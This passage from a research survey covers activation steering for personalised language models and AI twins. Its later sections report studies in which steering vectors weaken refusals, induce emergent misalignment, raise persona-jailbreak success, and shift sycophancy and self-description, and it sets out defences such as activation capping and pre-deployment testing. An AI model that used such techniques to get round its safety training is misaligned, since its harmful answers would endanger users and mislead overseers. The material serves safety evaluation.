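The second row shows that a person's own vector did not help. It did better than a stranger's only because the stranger's made the results worse. The vectors did hold something specific to each person, since it mattered whose vector the model used, but that information didn't improve on what the model could already do with the card and the adapter. A researcher with only the first row could have missed this and reasonably concluded that the vectors had captured how each person talks.

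*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem in a method that compresses a user's history into eight vectors that a frozen model takes as input. When the task was to sort news articles into categories, accuracy was 79.4% with the user's own history, 69.2% with a random other user's, and 77.1% for a model trained without any history. The 10.1-point gap between the first two therefore overstates the benefit of personalisation, since 7.9 points were harm from the wrong history and only 2.3 were a benefit from the right one (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

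Much of the harm came from a change of topic. When Romanova and colleagues gave the model only the categories of the articles in each history, the gap between the user's own history and a random user's was still 86% of its original size. Choosing a user with a similar history narrowed the original gap from 10.1 to 3.6 points. The same could be true of the CANDOR vectors. If one person's excerpts are about nursing and another's are about football, swapping their vectors changes the topic as well as the speaking style. A stricter control would use the vector of a stranger who talks about similar topics.

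Romanova and colleagues also warn against measuring the "none" condition by removing the history from a model trained to use it. That method put the benefit of the user's own history at 4.8 points, about twice the 2.3 points they found with a separately trained model. A similar bias in the twin study would have made a person's own vector look better than it was, yet using that vector only tied with using no vector.

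### What predicting liking leaves open

The experiment doesn't quite establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that sounding like the owner "is not the lever", because nobody measured whether the steered twins sounded like their owners. The comparison with no vector suggests that they didn't, or at least no more than the other twins did. The failure may mean either that a person's manner of speaking does little to predict whom they will get on with, or that these vectors didn't reproduce that manner. The researchers acknowledge that they tested two common ways of personalising style, not likeness to the owner itself.

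To separate the explanations, researchers would need a method shown to make a twin talk more like its owner without damaging the conversation. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* comes closer to measuring this likeness, though for written posts. It compares each output with both the target author's text and the source text. It also checks how many words the output shares with the target, which matters because simple prompting scored well on style partly by copying the author's example. A similar check would be useful for twins whose prompts include excerpts.

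These vectors also differed from most of the earlier ones because the researchers trained them instead of averaging activations. A trained vector can fit chance features of its examples as well as the style they share. Each person's excerpts came to about 1,200 words, including their partners' words, which is little material for a vector with thousands of numbers. StyleVector's difference of means would have required a second set of replies whose activations could be subtracted, such as the base twin's replies at the same points in the call. No one has tried this on the CANDOR twins, so the result doesn't show how well averaged vectors would work.

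Averaged vectors can change twins' answers when they target a state that people share. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, used Llama 3.1 8B to imitate 100 real people and tested whether vectors could replace a standard psychology exercise in which participants write about a time they felt grateful or powerless. For gratitude, Fan subtracted the average activation for people's descriptions of their morning routine from the average for their accounts of feeling grateful, and applied the same vector to every twin. At a strength of about 2.7, the vector raised the twins' ratings of their own gratitude as much as the writing exercise did, and higher strengths raised them more. For powerlessness, even the lowest strength tested was too strong.

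Fan also ran the twins with neither the exercise nor a vector. Leaving out the exercise was enough to make them report as much fatigue as twins that had written about being powerless. Without that condition, the effect of shortening the prompt would have been mistaken for an effect of the vector.

In the CANDOR study, the twins seem to be worse at judging a conversation than at holding one. Even after reading the real call, a twin identified which of the two people had liked the other more only 53% to 54% of the time, when chance is 50%. When Ye and colleagues put a person's average past rating in the prompt, the twin relied on it so heavily that substituting someone else's average reduced the correlation with the person's real ratings from 0.284 to 0.005. A small statistical model worked better. It learned from other real calls how to combine a twin's answers to seven questions, such as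 whether it felt liked, with the person's questionnaire and past ratings. With unsteered base twins, this raised ρ for the simulated conversations to 0.378.

That result may be specific to friendly first conversations. In a pilot with 1,030 pairs of people who had negotiated with each other, the same base model predicted liking with a ρ of 0.523 from the real negotiations but only 0.159 from simulated ones. The simulated negotiations lost most of the information about liking, so improving the twins' speech might matter more there.

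## Unintended changes in safety, accuracy and self-description

Ye and colleagues found faults in their steering vectors that routine checks of the output had missed. Some faults are even harder to find because they affect behaviour that nobody planned to measure. For example, a vector meant to make a model's prose livelier might also make the model more likely to answer dangerous requests, while the text stays fluent. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested for such side effects by giving steered models harmful requests, factual questions and questions about themselves.

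### From insecure code to harmful answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They used the term emergent misalignment for bad behavior in many areas that results from training on unsafe examples of one narrow task. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect without changing the model's weights. The vectors represented the shift in activations that such fine-tuning causes.

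Six open models received two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 requests) and HEx-PHI (300). Together these cover 16 categories, including disinformation, illegal goods and financial advice. An answer counted as misaligned only if an LLM judge found it harmful and reasonably coherent. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from each original model, the same model fine-tuned on insecure code, and the original model with the vector added.

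| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
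| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

Adding the vector derived from insecure code to Qwen3.5-27B led to harmful answers in all 16 categories. Vectors derived from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations also raised the rates on both tests. Steering had a larger effect than fine-tuning in every comparison, perhaps because the researchers multiplied the shift that fine-tuning had produced. The steered models' harmful answers were more usable because they contained less stray programming content.

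As a control, Cao and colleagues made a vector in the same way from a model fine-tuned on secure code. Adding it produced no harmful answers on either test, and all but one of the 613 answers were coherent. The content of the training data seems to matter, but they didn't scale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may also have changed the activations less. Oddly, the model fine-tuned on secure code did give harmful answers, at rates of 9.9% and 15.0%, so its vector evidently didn't capture everything that fine-tuning had changed.

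These tests may not measure emergent misalignment in the original sense. Betley and colleagues distinguished it from an ordinary loss of refusals, because a misaligned model may still refuse a direct harmful request while giving disturbing answers to open questions. Both of Cao and colleagues' tests consist of direct harmful requests, so they mainly show that refusals weakened across many subjects.

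A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading. When Qwen3.5-27B was tested at different steering strengths, the rate was 0.3% at the lowest strength, peaked at 37.4%, and fell to zero at the highest. At the highest strength, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent, so the model was producing almost no usable text, harmful or harmless.

### Refusals under ordinary vectors

Cao and colleagues derived their vectors from deliberately unsafe training data, and they caution that other vectors may not have the same effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for more ordinary traits and opinions, such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They tested six models on 100 harmful requests, either plain or combined with a simple jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training.

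Steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points with plain requests, but some vectors raised it by more than 30 points with jailbreaks. The largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50.

It was hard to guess from a trait's name whether its vector would make models comply more or refuse more. Vectors for openness and sycophancy generally made models comply more, as one might expect. But vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights made them refuse more, and the latter also led Qwen models to refuse many harmless requests.

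A vector's direction predicted its effect better. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction that largely controls refusal. In a toy model where the first number stands for openness and the second for refusal, adding the vector (3,−1) makes the model more open and less likely to refuse. On five of Li and colleagues' six models, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect under one jailbreak, but on the smallest model it explained almost none.

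Removing the overlap, which turns (3,−1) into (3,0), typically reduced the changes by only 15% to 25%. Refusal probably depends on more than one direction, and later layers may also recreate the removed part.

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) used training to find a better direction to remove. The training objective favours refusing harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered model does. Two constraints keep the steering effect close to the original and limit extra refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers across several attacks and three steered behaviours: corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness.

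| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The trained repair brought the rate below the unsteered baseline on both Qwen models and close to it on Llama. Much of the damage could therefore be separated from the intended effect. But training a repair for every vector would be more practical for a few shared personas than for a million individual users.

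None of these vectors targeted a writing style. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested a closer case, a vector that makes models answer in JSON (a structured data format). It weakened refusals of harmful requests, though less than a vector for general compliance did. Both vectors came from harmless data. A vector for bullet points or a formal tone might have a similar effect.

### Random vectors

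Some of the damage may come from disturbing the activations in any direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested 1,000 random vectors on each of three models, using 100 harmful requests that the models all refused without steering. Averaged over the vectors and requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%.

Sparse autoencoder features also averaged 4.6% on Llama, although at a different layer. Many of the most harmful features represented harmless concepts, such as providing a list of options. In a narrower test with one request, features produced harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors at the same layer and strength.

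The random vectors were three-quarters as long as a typical activation on Llama and half as long on Qwen. These lengths are comparable to a DimSteer slider set between 0.5 and 0.75, but far above the 10% limit in the study of AI twins. Despite such strong interventions, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by less than 1%.

Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the harmful features and the refusal direction, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result. Both could be right if a moderate vector weakens refusals by pointing against the refusal direction, while a large one disrupts the computation that produces refusals.

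A single random vector can be an unrepresentative control. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used ten random vectors and reported how much they varied. It also found that existing vectors for playing a role reduced sycophancy about as well as a vector made for that purpose, so a persona's side effects can also be useful.

### Accuracy and other behaviour

Steering tends to change scores on general tests only a little. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used five steering methods to reduce bias, reduce hallucinations or remove refusals in three small models, and measured what else changed on 18 datasets. Reasoning scores moved by less than 2 percentage points on average. Moral and political judgements changed more, as did social behaviour such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, by an average of over 10 points on Llama 3.1 8B and about 5 on the other two models.

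The effects on truthfulness were less consistent. When steering reduced hallucinations, the side effects were generally small. But steering against bias unpredictably changed how often Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B hallucinated. Steering models to stay consistent with a supplied text also moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

A gate that applies the vector only to relevant requests often reduced these side effects. It worked badly for bias because it applied the vector to too many ordinary prompts.

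These experiments didn't test steering towards a writing style or a user's persona, so they are indirect evidence about user vectors. Braun and colleagues provide more direct evidence about factual accuracy. When they steered models with strong sentiment vectors, the models' summaries included invented events.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, used persona vectors for sycophancy and hallucination, mainly during fine-tuning. They added the vector while training a model on examples of the unwanted trait, then removed it for testing. Because the vector supplies the trait during training, the weights should not need to learn it.

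Varying the steering strength changed MMLU accuracy by at most 2.1 points, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. The effect on refusals was much larger. With the hallucination vector, harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B on the HarmBench test fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, probably because steering offset damage from the fine-tuning data. Yet the hallucination score stayed at 70% or above on all three models, so the vector changed refusals more than the trait it was meant to suppress.

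The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction differed between safety tests. On Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on XSTest. Each figure comes from a single run, so changes this small may be noise.

### The "I'm just an AI" voice

Chat models often answer questions about themselves with disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) computed a difference-of-means vector for this habit in three models. The table shows how often the models gave a disclaimer when responding to prompts about themselves.

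| Model | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 52% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65% | 75% | 90% |

A random vector of the same length had little effect on Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's rate by 25 points. Subtracting the disclaimer vector lowered Qwen's rate by 10 points, so on Qwen only the increase from adding that vector is clearly specific to its direction. Maczan has no confirmed explanation for this.

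Disclaimers also depend on the chat template, which software normally uses to mark who is speaking in a conversation. Across eight models, removing the template lowered the average disclaimer rate from 53% to 36% and raised the share of answers that claimed some kind of experience, with phrases such as "I feel", from 1% to 15%. When Maczan removed the template but added the disclaimer vector, disclaimer rates in the three steered models returned to at least their usual levels.

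The chat models' weights were the same throughout, so what a model writes about its inner life depends partly on the formatting and on any added vector. If steering changes how often a model denies having feelings, that change is not evidence about whether it has them. Subtracting the disclaimer vector mostly left claims of experience unchanged, so denials and claims of experience aren't opposite ends of one scale.

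A style vector might accidentally change how a model describes itself. StyleVector subtracts the activations for machine-written text from those for a person's own writing, such as product reviews, which don't include disclaimers about being a language model. Its vectors could therefore make these disclaimers less common, and a user could wrongly conclude that the change reveals something about the model.

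### Distance from the default assistant

Disclaimers are part of a broader character, the helpful assistant that developers train a chat model to play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study from Anthropic and its research fellowships, measured where other characters lie in relation to it. The researchers used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. Have each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five different instructions for each role.
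2. Keep the answers in which the model took on the role, and average their activations to get role vectors.
3. Apply principal component analysis to the role vectors.

The main direction was very similar in all three models, with consultants and reviewers towards one end and ghosts and bards towards the other. The default assistant was 3% of the range from the consultants' end, but it was closer to the middle on the other leading directions.

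Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors. A persona's position is its projection onto this axis. Steering away from the assistant made models more likely to adopt another identity. For example, a steered Qwen told to act as an economist claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

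Models also moved along the axis without steering. Coding and editing requests kept them near the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures, questions about the model's own nature and requests for a particular authorial voice moved them away from it. The effect of asking for an authorial voice suggests that some style vectors would also move models away from the assistant persona.

Models further from the assistant persona tended to give more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance alone doesn't make a persona harmful, since the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

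To limit this movement, the researchers used activation capping, which changes an activation only if it falls below a threshold τ on the axis:

h' = h − u·min(h·u − τ, 0)

Here u is the axis scaled to length 1. Suppose u = (1,0), the threshold τ is 5, and a style vector has moved the activation from (5,0) to (3,3). Its projection onto u is now 3, which is 2 below the threshold, so capping adds 2u and gives (5,3). The activation returns to its original position along the axis and keeps the part of the style change perpendicular to the axis. If the projection had been 5 or more, capping would have changed nothing.

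On Qwen and Llama, capping activations at several layers reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores for instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same or rose slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold partly based on these same tests, so the results may be somewhat too favorable. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave success rates of 26% to 35%.

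The four ability tests didn't cover creative writing or role-play, where staying close to the assistant persona is most likely to be a drawback. Thresholds may also need adjusting for each language, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set in English did not transfer to other languages.

### Checks before deploying a user vector

One vector can weaken refusals while another made by the same method strengthens them, so a company has to test the vectors it will actually use. The tests should match the product's steering strength, prompt and languages, and compare at least these versions of the model:

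- The model with the user's vector.
- The model without a vector.
- The model with several random vectors of the same length.
- The model with the strongest combination of vectors that users can select.

Evaluators should test each version on plain harmful requests, harmful requests with known jailbreaks, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. It makes sense to use more than one safety benchmark, because the benchmarks disagreed in Tang and colleagues' study, and to add tests of factual accuracy and sycophancy. Evaluators should also score coherence separately so that incoherent text doesn't count as safe.

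The number of requests also matters. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 independent requests could still give them about 3% of the time, which is only a little below the average that Korznikov and colleagues found with random vectors.

*Persona Non Grata* (2026) argues that testing a persona's safety with only one method is incomplete. A persona that passes a safety test when described in a prompt therefore needs testing again when a vector produces it. Asking the steered model whether it is still safe can't replace this test, because the vector may also have changed how the model answers that question.

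Fully testing a separate vector for each of a million users would be expensive. A company could first calculate each vector's overlap with the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis, then fully test the vectors with unusual overlaps and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because the harmful features in Korznikov and colleagues' study had almost no overlap with the refusal direction.

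Systems such as FleetPilot are harder to check because they assemble new vectors for each request. Their developers would need to test a large sample of these, limit the vectors' length, and repeat the tests as users' histories grow.
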